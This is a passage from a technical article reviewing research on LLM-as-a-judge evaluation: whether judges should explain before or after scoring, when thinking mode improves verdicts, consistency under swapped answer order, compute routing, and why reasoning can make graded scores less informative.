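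They conjecture that when ChatGPT "knows it needs to explain the ratings", it tends to give ratings that are easier to explain, and that these are closer to human ratings. For the bridge summary, a 2 would be easier to justify than a 5 because the explanation could point to the disordered sentences.

But the conjecture assumes that defending a poor rating is noticeably harder for a model than defending a good one. Zheng and colleagues' example of the two answers about business etiquette suggests otherwise, because GPT-4 wrote convincing reasons for opposite choices when the answers swapped places.

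The free-text results are a bigger problem for the idea that written rationales help. Chiang and Lee at first thought that free text worked better than score-only because it let ChatGPT add explanations, but they found that most outputs contained only a number, as under score-only. The correlation for coherence rose from 0.344 to 0.460 even though the prompt didn't ask for reasons and ChatGPT mostly gave none, so removing the score-only restriction seems to have helped by itself.

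As a rough comparison, the Pearson correlation averaged over the four SummEval qualities is 0.347 for score-only, 0.434 for free text and 0.498 for score-then-explain. Free text therefore achieves more than half of the gain from score-only to score-then-explain. On Topical-Chat, the averages are 0.442, 0.541 and 0.537, so asking for an explanation brings no gain over free text. Across all eight qualities, score-then-explain has a higher correlation than free text on four and a lower one on four.

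Free text is also an imperfect control because it changes the question as well as the form of the answer. The coherence question adds a short explanation, "how well do the sentences in the summary fit together?" The relevance question combines two yes-or-no questions and then asks for a score from 1 to 5. Relevance is also the only quality for which free text did worse than score-only. Score-then-explain's biggest lead over free text, 0.185 on relevance, may therefore be partly due to a badly worded question. Its lead of 0.097 on coherence is better evidence for the conjecture.

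One way to test the conjecture is to ask for unrelated text after the score, such as a list of the people in the article. If this raised the correlation as much as asking for reasons, the need to justify the rating couldn't be the explanation. Chiang and Lee had no such condition, so the conjecture remains untested.

### Reasons first or score first?

Chiang and Lee found no significant difference between having the judge analyse before scoring and after, but some later researchers have treated the order as settled. *BatchEval* (2024), which has a judge score several texts together, cites Chiang and Lee for the claim that analysing first "typically performs better", and builds on it.

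Asking a judge model for its reasons before or after the score can change the score. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, asked four GPT models to rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1, for no issues, to 10, for severe problems. With one output format, GPT-4-0613 gave an average of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. The two GPT-3.5 models also tended to give harsher scores with reasons first. A newer version of GPT-4 was slightly less harsh with reasons first, at 7.54 compared with 7.69 with the score first.

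Chen and colleagues suggest that writing reasons before the score might help the model understand the task more fully and follow its requirements more closely. Their prompt included five special rules, one of which was to give more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. When they removed these rules and repeated the test on one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the order of reasons and score made less difference. This fits Chiang and Lee's observation that, with the mismatched fluency criteria, ChatGPT seemed to follow its instructions more closely when it analysed first.

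Chen and colleagues didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so the shift from 3.26 to 5.34 doesn't show whether the scores became more accurate. Suppose people rate three sets of dialogues 3, 5 and 8. If a judge gives them 1, 3 and 6, its scores are two points too low on average, but they put the sets in the right order and have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the human ratings. Another judge that gives 6, 5 and 5 matches the human average exactly, but its correlation is about −0.80.

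The choice of dialogues makes the shift even harder to interpret. Every set had at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction, so harsher scores could reflect either better judgement or a tendency to find fault with everything. There were no faultless dialogues to test for that tendency.

The same experiment offers some evidence on Chiang and Lee's conjecture. GPT-4-0613's average score hardly changed when the prompt asked for reasons after the score, rising from 3.13 to 3.26. For the newer GPT-4, the same request raised the average from 6.74 to 7.69 in one output format and lowered it from 8.18 to 7.55 in another. So asking for an explanation can change a score even when the score comes first, but not in a consistent direction.

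Two studies that did use human ratings disagree about whether a judge model should write its analysis before or after its verdict. Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, had open models judge whether conversations with a task-oriented assistant were satisfactory. Human raters had scored the conversations from 1 to 5, and Jia and colleagues counted 3 or below as a defect. The models judged more accurately when they analysed the dialogue before giving the label.

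In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that their judge model agreed better with human ratings when they asked for the score first instead of the explanation. They were studying ways to make a model write about a chosen concept or avoid toxic language, and they used OLMo2-32B-IT, an open model, to judge the results on a scale of 0 to 2. They had adapted their prompts from earlier work that asked for the explanation first. Asking for the score first also shortened each judgement from about 150 tokens to about 10.

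Macocco and colleagues report this finding in only a few lines of an appendix and give no agreement figures for the explanation-first version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. For the score-first version, linear kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses) was 0.856 for toxicity, 0.779 for whether the concept was present, 0.620 for fluency and 0.456 for whether the text followed the instruction. The human raters were the researchers themselves, though they didn't know which method had produced each text.

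The studies may disagree because their tasks differ. A conversation with an assistant can run to more than 20 turns, and a judge that writes an analysis can note where something went wrong before it decides. Macocco and colleagues' judge had to decide things like whether a passage of up to 100 tokens was about carrots. That takes little reasoning, and writing an explanation could lead the judge to a worse answer. Neither study tested this, and they also used different models.

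Cost is easier to compare. A developer who needs only the number can stop a score-then-explain judge as soon as it has written the score, so this prompt costs hardly more than score-only, though it then leaves no rationale to read. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) point out in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* that stopping early makes score-then-explain much cheaper and faster than explain-then-score.

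### Tests on later models

Stureborg and colleagues also tested reasoning on SummEval, and got a result that seems to contradict Chiang and Lee's. They ran GPT-3.5-Turbo at a range of temperatures and averaged ten outputs at each. Without reasoning, the judge got steadily worse as the temperature rose. With reasoning, it improved sharply up to a temperature of about 0.5, then levelled off or declined. They think a higher temperature produces more varied explanations, whose errors are less likely to coincide. But a single score without reasoning at temperature 0 beat the best result with reasoning.

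Much of the disagreement may come from the rating scale. Chiang and Lee's judge rated SummEval texts from 1 to 5. At temperature 0, a judge can give only five different scores on that scale, so many texts tie. Stureborg and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10. In a separate test with GPT-4, they found that averaging ten outputs at temperature 1 raised the mean Kendall correlation from 0.339 to 0.397 on a scale of 1 to 5, but lowered it from 0.428 to 0.389 on a scale of 1 to 10. Sampling at a high temperature may therefore have helped Chiang and Lee's judges for a reason that doesn't apply to a finer scale. In their published prompt, Stureborg and colleagues also ask for a rationale after the score. If they used that prompt for the condition without reasoning, the condition was closer to score-then-explain than to score-only.

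They then compared three complete methods, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, on RoSE, a benchmark whose human annotations record how many of a text's individual facts its summary captures. The methods were their own prompt for a single score from 1 to 10 at temperature 0, G-Eval, and Chiang and Lee's score-then-explain. At a 90% confidence level, their prompt did significantly better than G-Eval on both news articles and chat dialogues. It also did better than score-then-explain on both, but that lead was significant only on the news articles. The best method's Kendall correlation on the news articles was only 0.220.

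The evaluation steps in the winning prompt came from the procedure that the human annotators had followed. Such steps can give a judge information that a model couldn't work out by rephrasing the criterion. G-Eval's generated steps also led to more outputs with text but no usable score. The three methods differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show how much either of these differences mattered.

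*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* provides a cleaner test of rationales, with GPT-4o as the judge. The texts were responses from BIGGEN-Bench, which covers nine kinds of task and has detailed handwritten criteria for each question. The judge gave its score either directly or after reasoning, and the researchers removed the criteria, the reference answer or both. These are the correlations with human ratings, using the average of five sampled scores:

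| What the prompt contained | Direct score | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Reasoning made practically no difference when the prompt included detailed criteria. It helped most when the judge had neither criteria nor a reference answer. Such a judge has to work out what a good response would contain, and it can do that in a written rationale. But reasoning was a poor substitute for the missing information. The direct judge lost 0.242 without it, and reasoning recovered only 0.065 of that.

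Averaging was more useful than reasoning when the prompt was complete. A single direct score had a correlation of 0.636 with human ratings when the judge always chose its most likely next token. Averaging five sampled scores raised the correlation to 0.664, while reasoning before a single score gave 0.635. The researchers recommend averaging direct scores, which also takes less computation than generating rationales. Their experiment didn't include generated evaluation steps.

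Reasoning also made the scores more repeatable when information was missing. Without criteria, Krippendorff's alpha across the five samples was 0.818 for direct scores and 0.909 with reasoning. Repeatable scores can still be wrong, and the correlation with human ratings rose by only 0.021.

Testing one change at a time can be misleading if the value of a rationale depends on what else is in the prompt. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents a search method designed to deal with this problem. It treats generated steps as one choice and the rationale as another, with three options: none, before the score or after it. With six other choices, such as the rating scale and the number of examples, there are 12,960 possible prompts.

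Wen and colleagues' method starts from a common prompt, changes one feature at a time, and keeps the prompts whose scores agree best with human ratings on half of the data. It then tests the best prompt on the other half. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B as judges, the prompts it found improved on the standard MT-Bench prompt by an average of 29.4%. They also report better results than G-Eval and Chiang and Lee's method with only 5% as many outputs. This is a good reason to search for a prompt that suits the task, but the winning prompts differ from the standard one in several ways, so we can't tell from the overall improvement how much the steps or the rationale contributed.

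A brief search found no 2026 study that tests the two techniques separately on current models, though one may exist. Han and Kim found that G-Eval prompts and the benchmarks' own guidelines did about equally well, but they didn't vary the rationale. The closest study is Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which compared ratings from ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, with human ratings of how positive or how toxic more than 500 sentences were. The shortest prompt contained little more than the task and the scale. A middle version added more detailed instructions and three examples. The longest also had a step-by-step procedure, a description of each point on the scale, scoring principles and more examples.

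For sentiment, the additions had almost no effect, and Krippendorff's alpha between the judges and the human ratings stayed between 0.963 and 0.964. For toxicity, on which people agreed less with one another, alpha rose from 0.910 to 0.941. The typical gap between the toxicity scores and the human average also shrank from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a scale of 1 to 7.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff included the step-by-step procedure only in the longest prompt, along with several other additions, so it's unclear how much of the gain on toxicity came from the procedure. The sentiment results suggest that a step-by-step procedure helps little when the judge already agrees closely with people. The study can't show how much a written rationale helps, because all ten judges are reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer even when the prompt asks only for a score.

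## When does reasoning make a verdict more accurate, and when less?

Besides agreement with human ratings, judges can be tested on verdicts that are objectively right or wrong, such as which of two solutions to a maths problem is correct. Reasoning often makes these verdicts more accurate, but it helps much less when the prompt already contains the answer, and it sometimes turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

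Researchers use "reasoning" for three different things. One is a rationale that a developer asks for in the prompt, as Chiang and Lee did. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by comparing judges that explained their verdicts with judges that gave only a verdict.

Other researchers study thinking mode, which developers can switch off in some models. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts from the same models with thinking on and off. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested judges that all reasoned step by step, but only some did so in thinking mode.

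Developers can also train a model specifically to reason about verdicts. Thinking mode usually comes from training on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code, so a model can reason well without having been trained to judge.

### The same judge with thinking on and off

Zhang and colleagues used three Qwen3 models as judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a question and two responses and named the better response. The same model gave verdicts with and without reasoning, so a difference in size or training can't explain the gap between them.

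The prompts were almost identical. Before its verdict, the judge had to write "a short explanation" with thinking off and "an explanation" with thinking on. The experiment therefore measures what long thinking adds to a short rationale, not what reasoning adds to a verdict with no rationale.

These are the overall results:

| Judge | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens used with thinking on |
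|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1 times as many |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 times as many |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 times as many |

Thinking removed between a quarter and a third of each judge's errors. It also let the 4B judge overtake the 8B judge without thinking, but at a high price in tokens. (The token figures come from runs in which the judge decided for itself whether to think, and it did so for more than 99% of pairs.)

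A second pair of models showed a larger gain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 67.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version trained on the output of a reasoning model, was right 79.9% of the time and used 4.1 times as many tokens. Because the two models were trained differently, some of the 12.6-point gain may come from training rather than reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues found that thinking improved accuracy mainly in maths and coding on all three benchmarks they used: JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. It helped little with safety and knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Larger judges also had less to gain from thinking because they made fewer mistakes without it.

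### Three examples of what thinking changes

Zhang and colleagues read individual verdicts and found three patterns. Thinking helps when a judge has to verify something, makes no difference when the better response is obvious, and hurts when it introduces irrelevant considerations.

The paper's example of verification is a JudgeBench problem that depends on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7 up to 50, and 49 contributes a second factor because it is 7 × 7, so the count is 8. With thinking off, the judge preferred a response that missed the extra factor, because its explanation was more detailed. With thinking on, the judge did the calculation and chose the other response.

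Thinking was unnecessary for judging two answers to why Mars looks red, because the judge only needed to recall a fact. One response attributed the colour to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and the judge chose correctly both with and without thinking.

Reasoning made the verdict wrong on a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. With thinking off, the judge again preferred the more detailed response, which this time was correct. With thinking on, it decided the right option was the one about a 128 Hz tuning fork and chose the wrong response.

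Zhang and colleagues think the judge broadened the question too much. The example also fits the simpler explanation that the judge lacked the medical fact it needed and reasoned its way to a wrong answer. A judge can use extra reasoning to carry out a calculation, but not to fill in a missing medical fact.

The maths and medical examples also show that a judge can be right for a poor reason. It favoured the more detailed response in both, but was right in only one. Trying to solve the problem instead of relying on detail should make the judge more accurate if it can solve the problem. If it can't, favouring detail may work better, at least on a benchmark where the more detailed response is often correct.

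### Ten points for less than twice the compute?

Jayarao and colleagues report a larger benefit from thinking. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, showing each pair of responses in both orders. They report that thinking raised the 4B judge's accuracy by 10.5 points on average and used 1.8 times as much computation. In Zhang and colleagues' overall figures, the same judge gained 4.5 points and used 6.3 times as many tokens.

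The results by category explain much of the difference. "Chat Hard" contains pairs where the better response is hard to identify, and "Reasoning" contains maths and code.

| Category | 1.7B, thinking off | 1.7B, thinking on | 4B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on | 4B, thinking off, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Chat Hard | 46.6% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
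| Safety | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning | 65.8% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

The 4B judge gained about 19 points on each of Chat Hard and Reasoning, but only 1 point on Chat and 3.5 on Safety. The average gain of 10.5 points weights all four categories equally, so almost 90% of it comes from Chat Hard and Reasoning. On a benchmark of only ordinary chat and safety questions, the same judge would have shown a gain of about 2 points.

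The benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used include many items where thinking helps less. Half of the JudgeBench pairs test knowledge, and a quarter of RewardBench 2 covers safety, while only a tenth covers maths.

The two studies also measure computation differently. Zhang and colleagues count the tokens the judge generates. Jayarao and colleagues count floating-point operations, the arithmetic the model performs, including the arithmetic for processing the prompt. Suppose a prompt with two long responses has 1,000 tokens, and the judge generates 100 tokens without thinking and 900 with it. Thinking then multiplies the generated tokens by nine, but the total tokens processed only by about 1.7, from 1,100 to 1,900.

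Both measures are valid, but the number of generated tokens is usually a better guide to waiting time and cost, because models process input much faster than they generate output and commercial services tend to charge more for output.

Thinking multiplied the 4B judge's computation by 2.5 on Reasoning pairs, where it helped most, and by 1.5 on Chat and Safety pairs. This makes sense if the judge was working through the problems. A developer who judges mainly maths should therefore expect to use more computation than the average suggests.

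In the same table, the 1.7B judge with thinking on beat the 4B judge with thinking off by about 10 points on Reasoning and matched it on Chat Hard, but scored 12.5 points lower on Safety. So thinking could make up for a smaller model on tasks that required working something out, but not on those that required knowing or applying a policy.

Thinking raised the accuracy of the smallest judge, a 0.6B model, from 64.0% to 83.0% on Chat and from 51.5% to 70.3% on Reasoning. On Chat Hard and Safety, its accuracy stayed below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

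On Safety, a rubric helped the larger judges much more than thinking did. The rubrics described what a proper refusal contains and included a warning against refusing harmless requests. With thinking off, they raised the 4B judge's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3% and the 1.7B judge's from 71.6% to 84.5%, using about 1.25 times the computation. Jayarao and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent across model sizes, but the rubric lowered the 0.6B judge's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%.

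This is likely because a safety verdict depends on rules that someone has chosen. If a judge model lacks the rule for whether a partly helpful refusal is acceptable, it can't work that rule out by reasoning for longer, but a sentence in the prompt can supply it.

Other ways of using extra computation did worse. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised the 4B judge's average accuracy by 4.5 points but took about eight times the computation. Combining several verdicts made without thinking took three times the computation and added less than 1 point.

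*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* found that averaging repeated scores did better, but averaging can't make a choice between two responses more fine-grained, as it can with a score. If a judge always misses the same mistake in a proof, it will make the same wrong choice each time it is asked.

### When a ten-token verdict is better

Laddha and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for maths. They asked small open judges, with at most 14 billion parameters, to mark answers as correct or incorrect. Two other models had written the answers to questions from eight datasets. Thirteen judges gave their verdicts both in a single word, with a limit of 10 tokens, and after step-by-step reasoning, with a limit of 8,192.

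On the three maths datasets, the quick verdict was more accurate for eight of the 13 judges, typically by 2 to 7 points per dataset. On the three general datasets, which test common sense and truthfulness, reasoning was more accurate for eight of the 13. The largest improvement was on WinoGrande, whose questions ask which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy there from 71.4% to 94.6%.

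Whether the judge was given the correct answer largely explains the conflicting results on maths. Laddha and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, along with a worked solution where the dataset had one. A judge that is told the answer is 8 only has to check whether the student also wrote 8, whereas a judge in JudgeBench has to work out the answer itself. "Maths" is therefore too broad a category for predicting whether reasoning will help.

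*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* points the same way, since reasoning helped GPT-4o most when the prompt contained neither criteria nor a reference answer.

The WinoGrande result is harder to explain. Laddha and colleagues suggest that ten tokens are too few for working out what a pronoun refers to, but the judge had the correct answer to these questions too. Perhaps it needed a step or two of reasoning to match a student's long answer to the listed options. A direct test would be to reword the reference answer so that the judge could compare it with the student's answer without those steps.

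The labels may also favour quick verdicts. A program marked an answer as correct if its final result matched the reference, regardless of the steps. The ten-token prompt also had the judge look only at the final answer. A judge that reasoned at length might find a real error in a solution that reached the right number by luck, reject the solution, and be marked wrong.

Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on the judge's size as well as the task. Averaged over all eight datasets, all four judges with at least 8 billion parameters did better with quick verdicts, while seven of the nine smaller judges did better with reasoning. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 89.6% with quick verdicts and 87.2% with reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B scored 43.2% with quick verdicts and 65.5% with reasoning. Laddha and colleagues attribute the effect to the structure of the task and not to the judge's ability,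 because the same judge can gain in one domain and lose in another, but their averages suggest that both play a part.

The judges also scored 80 conversations from MT-Bench, and here models trained to reason did better. Phi-4 came first at marking answers but ninth on MT-Bench, where its Spearman correlation with the reference scores was 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a related model that always reasons, came first with 0.57. The reference scores came from two much larger models, though, so the higher correlation shows closer agreement with those models, and not necessarily with people.

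### Does a rationale make a judge more consistent?

A judge can't be right both times if it prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first. Feng and colleagues used this to test judges without human labels. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 judges compare every pair in both orders, with ties allowed. They measured instability as the share of pairs for which the judge's preference changed when the order was swapped.

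The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini-2.5-Flash and were much closer in quality. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Easy, with rationale | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with rationale | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
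| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.191 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

On the easy set, removing the rationale made ten of the 13 judges less stable. On the hard set, it made seven less stable and six more stable. Feng and colleagues conclude that removing the rationale hurts weaker models most, while some of the strongest do just as well without it. This holds for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, but GPT-4o-mini, one of the least stable judges on the hard set, improved without a rationale.

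The maths results are the most puzzling. Without a rationale, 12 of the 13 judges were less stable on the easy set, but nine were more stable on the hard set.

Ties may be part of the reason. Calling a pair a tie in both orders counts as consistent, so a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect 0. Several of Gemini-2.5-Flash's solutions to a maths problem may well reach the same result by similar steps. A judge that gives only a verdict can call them equal, while one that has to write an explanation may find a small difference to write about, which may not be the same one each time.

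So we can't infer from a change in stability whether accuracy changed in the same direction. Stability is more useful for comparing models. Across the 13 judges, instability had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on labelled questions from RewardBench 2.

Feng and colleagues also made one model, gpt-oss-120b, think longer before answering by raising its reasoning setting from low to high. Its verdicts became more consistent, but they describe the improvement as minor. They report a larger benefit from having a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, which reduced instability by 16.1%. They think that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. A fixed rubric prevents that, whereas the criteria can change again each time the judge writes a new rationale.

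### Paying for reasoning only where it helps

If thinking changes few verdicts on easy pairs, a developer can save money by turning it on only for harder pairs. The simplest method is to ask the judge whether it needs to think. Zhang and colleagues tried this with their three Qwen3 judges, but the judges answered yes for at least 99.5% of pairs, so the method saved almost nothing.

They then trained a router, a small separate network that decides whether to switch thinking on for each pair. To produce its training data, they had each judge compare about 40,000 pairs in both modes, and recorded whether each verdict was correct and how many tokens it took. The router sees only a numerical representation of the question and the two responses. It learns a policy π, which gives the probability of thinking for each pair, by solving

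maximise E[*r*] subject to E[*c*] ≤ *C*

Here *r* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, *c* is the cost relative to a verdict without thinking, and *C* is the budget. If thinking costs 6 times as much and the budget is 2, the router can use thinking for about a fifth of pairs, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. With the 1.7B judge, thinking costs 19 times as much, so the same budget allows it for only about one pair in 18.

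A router trained on one kind of question may do badly on another. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues train it on a pessimistic version of its data, in which pairs that the judge got wrong count for more. A pair's weight is proportional to exp((*r̄* − *r*)/τ), where *r* is the pair's reward, *r̄* is the average reward and τ controls how strong the effect is. With τ = 1, which they used for the benchmarks, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a correct one. They can give more weight to pairs that take more compute to judge in the same way, which helps the router stay within its budget but makes it less likely to use thinking.

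With the two Llama-based judges, the router reached 79.4% accuracy at a cost of 2.05, compared with 79.9% at a cost of 4.12 when the reasoning judge handled every pair. At a cost of 2.89 it reached 80.9%, slightly better than reasoning every time. This is possible because the judge gets some pairs, like the medical question, right only without reasoning. The saving came from picking the right pairs, since choosing them at random gave 76.1% at a cost of 3.15.

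A router is probably worth building only for a large volume of varied judgements, because the developer first has to run both modes on thousands of labelled pairs. A developer whose judge only compares proofs could leave thinking on, and one whose judge checks answers against a known result could try leaving it off.

### Training a judge to reason

The Qwen3 judges learned to reason by solving problems, and Zhang and colleagues take their results as evidence that the skill carries over to judging. Reinforcement learning can also train a model on judging directly. The model writes its reasoning and a verdict, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to produce similar outputs when the reward is high. Zhang and colleagues cite J1, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM among the methods that have improved judges this way.

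Labelled pairs suit this kind of training because a program can check the verdict. If the dataset records response A as better, the model earns the reward for choosing A. This reward can improve reasoning that leads to correct verdicts without anybody grading the reasoning. Because it depends only on the verdict, it doesn't penalise a rationale that gives wrong reasons for a correct verdict.

Feng and colleagues compared two sizes of JudgeLRM with the models they were trained from. Training reduced the 7B model's instability on the hard set from 0.815 to 0.643, but raised the 3B model's from 0.687 to 0.757. The researchers suggest that the smaller model was more easily misled by errors and human biases in the training data.

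They also tested M-Prometheus-7B, which other developers had trained from the same starting model on 480,000 examples of assessments and comparisons. Its instability was 0.528, lower than JudgeLRM-7B's. Of the five kinds of question in the hard set, JudgeLRM-7B was more stable only on maths, where its instability was 0.404 compared with 0.491 for M-Prometheus-7B. This fits the pattern from thinking mode, where reasoning helps most when the judge has something to calculate.

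These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Unlike its starting model, JudgeLRM was trained both on many labelled verdicts and to reason about them, and M-Prometheus had different training data. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same pairs with the same reward, but let only one of them reason, while the other would output just a verdict.

### Was the baseline really free of reasoning?

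The gain from reasoning is always measured against a judge that is meant to answer without reasoning, but some of these baseline judges reasoned anyway. Zhang and colleagues' judges wrote a short explanation even with thinking off, so the study's figures could understate the gain over a verdict with no explanation.

Feng and colleagues' verdict-only prompt told judges not to provide an explanation, which restricts only their output. Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are trained to reason before they answer, and an instruction about the output doesn't stop them from reasoning. Without a written rationale, their instability on the hard set barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.244 for Gemini and from 0.396 to 0.413 for DeepSeek-R1. This doesn't show that they judge equally well without reasoning, because they may have done the same reasoning in both conditions and left out the explanation in one.

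Laddha and colleagues tested the three Phi-4 models that always reason before answering only with the long token limit, and left them out of the comparison. With a limit of 10 tokens, these models would have run out before reaching a verdict. If the study had asked for a one-word answer without limiting the tokens, the models could have reasoned at length first, and the results would have looked like quick verdicts.

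If a judge does hidden reasoning in the baseline, the benefit of reasoning usually looks smaller than it is. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time without reasoning and 90% with it. If it reasons in 40% of the cases where it was told not to, and those cases are no harder or easier than the rest, its measured baseline will be 84%, and the apparent gain will be 6 points instead of 10. On tasks where reasoning makes the judge less accurate, hidden reasoning would make that loss look smaller too.

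Researchers can check for this by recording how many tokens the judge generates for each verdict, including any reasoning it doesn't display. The check matters more as judges improve, because many of the strongest models now reason by default. Most of the clean comparisons come from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, where a researcher can turn thinking off and confirm that it stayed off. Zhang and colleagues found less room for improvement in larger judges, so a frontier model might gain less from thinking on the same pairs. It could still gain a lot on problems that are too hard for it to answer correctly without reasoning.

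## Why can reasoning make a graded score less informative?

Scoring two decent summaries requires finer distinctions than picking the correct one of two proofs, because both summaries may deserve about a 3 and the developer wants to know which is slightly better. The scores often don't show this, but the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score may. If the judge reasons before it scores, those probabilities may not show the difference either.

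### From several possible scores to one

The summary of the Mill Street bridge article covers the main points in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answering without reasoning assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to coherence scores of 2, 3 and 4. Its most likely score is 2. G-Eval uses the probability-weighted mean, which is 2.5. The mean is half a point higher because the judge gave a combined probability of 0.4 to scores above 2.

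Now suppose the judge writes a rationale before the score. On one run it starts with "The sentences don't connect", and everything it writes afterwards depends partly on that sentence. After it has described the disorder, the probability of a 2 may be 0.99. On another run it starts with "The summary covers the main points, though out of order", and a 3 becomes almost certain. In either case the rationale may already have stated the decision, so that the score token mostly repeats it.

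If *r* is a rationale and *s* a score, the probability of each score over all possible rationales is

p(s) = Σ p(r) · p(s | r)

A developer who runs the judge once sees only p(s | r), the score distribution for a single rationale. The score may still vary between a 2 and a 3 across runs, depending on which rationale the judge writes. The total variance of the score is the average variance within a rationale plus the variance of the mean score between rationales. Reasoning can move almost all of the variance between rationales, where a single run can't measure it.

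This narrowing is sometimes justified. If the reasoning reveals that a summary has "six weeks" where the article has "six months", the judge is right to rule out a high score for consistency. The score loses information when the rationale adopts one of several defensible readings and the judge then ignores the others.

### A worked example

Suppose that without reasoning, a judge gives text A a 7 with probability 0.6 or an 8 with probability 0.4. It gives text B a 7 with probability 0.6 or a 6 with probability 0.4. The judge clearly leans towards A, but whether the developer finds out depends on how they extract the score:

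| Method | Score for A | Score for B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest score | 7 | 7 | Always a tie |
| Mean score | 7.4 | 6.6 | A always wins |
| One rationale per text | 7 or 8 | 6 or 7 | A wins 64% of the time, tie 36% |
| Average of five rationales per text | About 7.4 | About 6.6 | A wins 99.4% of the time, tie 0.6% |

With one rationale each, the texts tie when both get a 7, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With five each, the average scores tie only if all ten scores are 7. As the number of rationales grows, the averages approach 7.4 and 6.6.

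B can never win here because its scores never exceed A's, but two closer texts can end up in the wrong order. For example, C might get a 7 or an 8 with equal probability, while D gets a 7 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3. With one rationale per text, D scores higher than C 15% of the time. With 20 rationales per text, D still comes out ahead about 7% of the time.

All of this assumes that each rationale acts as a random draw from the probabilities the judge had before it reasoned. Real reasoning can change those probabilities, for better or worse. The assumption also fails under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most likely next token. A greedy judge writes essentially the same rationale for a given text every time, so if both texts get a 7, repeating the run doesn't break the tie.

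### What happened when judges stopped explaining

The main evidence on narrowing comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested four judges, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-2-7B, on RewardBench and MT-Bench. They ran each judge with and without a rationale, and took its verdict from both the most likely score and the mean of its score distribution.

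The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. One reason is that it can separate texts like A and B, whose most likely scores tie. The mean also has the lowest expected squared error if the judge's probabilities are right. For example, if text A deserves a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, an estimate of 7 has an expected squared error of 0.40, while an estimate of 7.4 has one of 0.24. However, the 120 cases all reuse the same four judges and two datasets, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 independent tests would be.

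A later study, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), also supports using the mean score. It tested small open judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters on five rating scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. In most of the usable runs, the mean score matched human rankings better than the likeliest score did. The comparison may slightly understate the mean's advantage, because it leaves out runs where a correlation can't be calculated, such as those where a judge gave every text the same score. That is more likely to happen with whole-number scores than with means.

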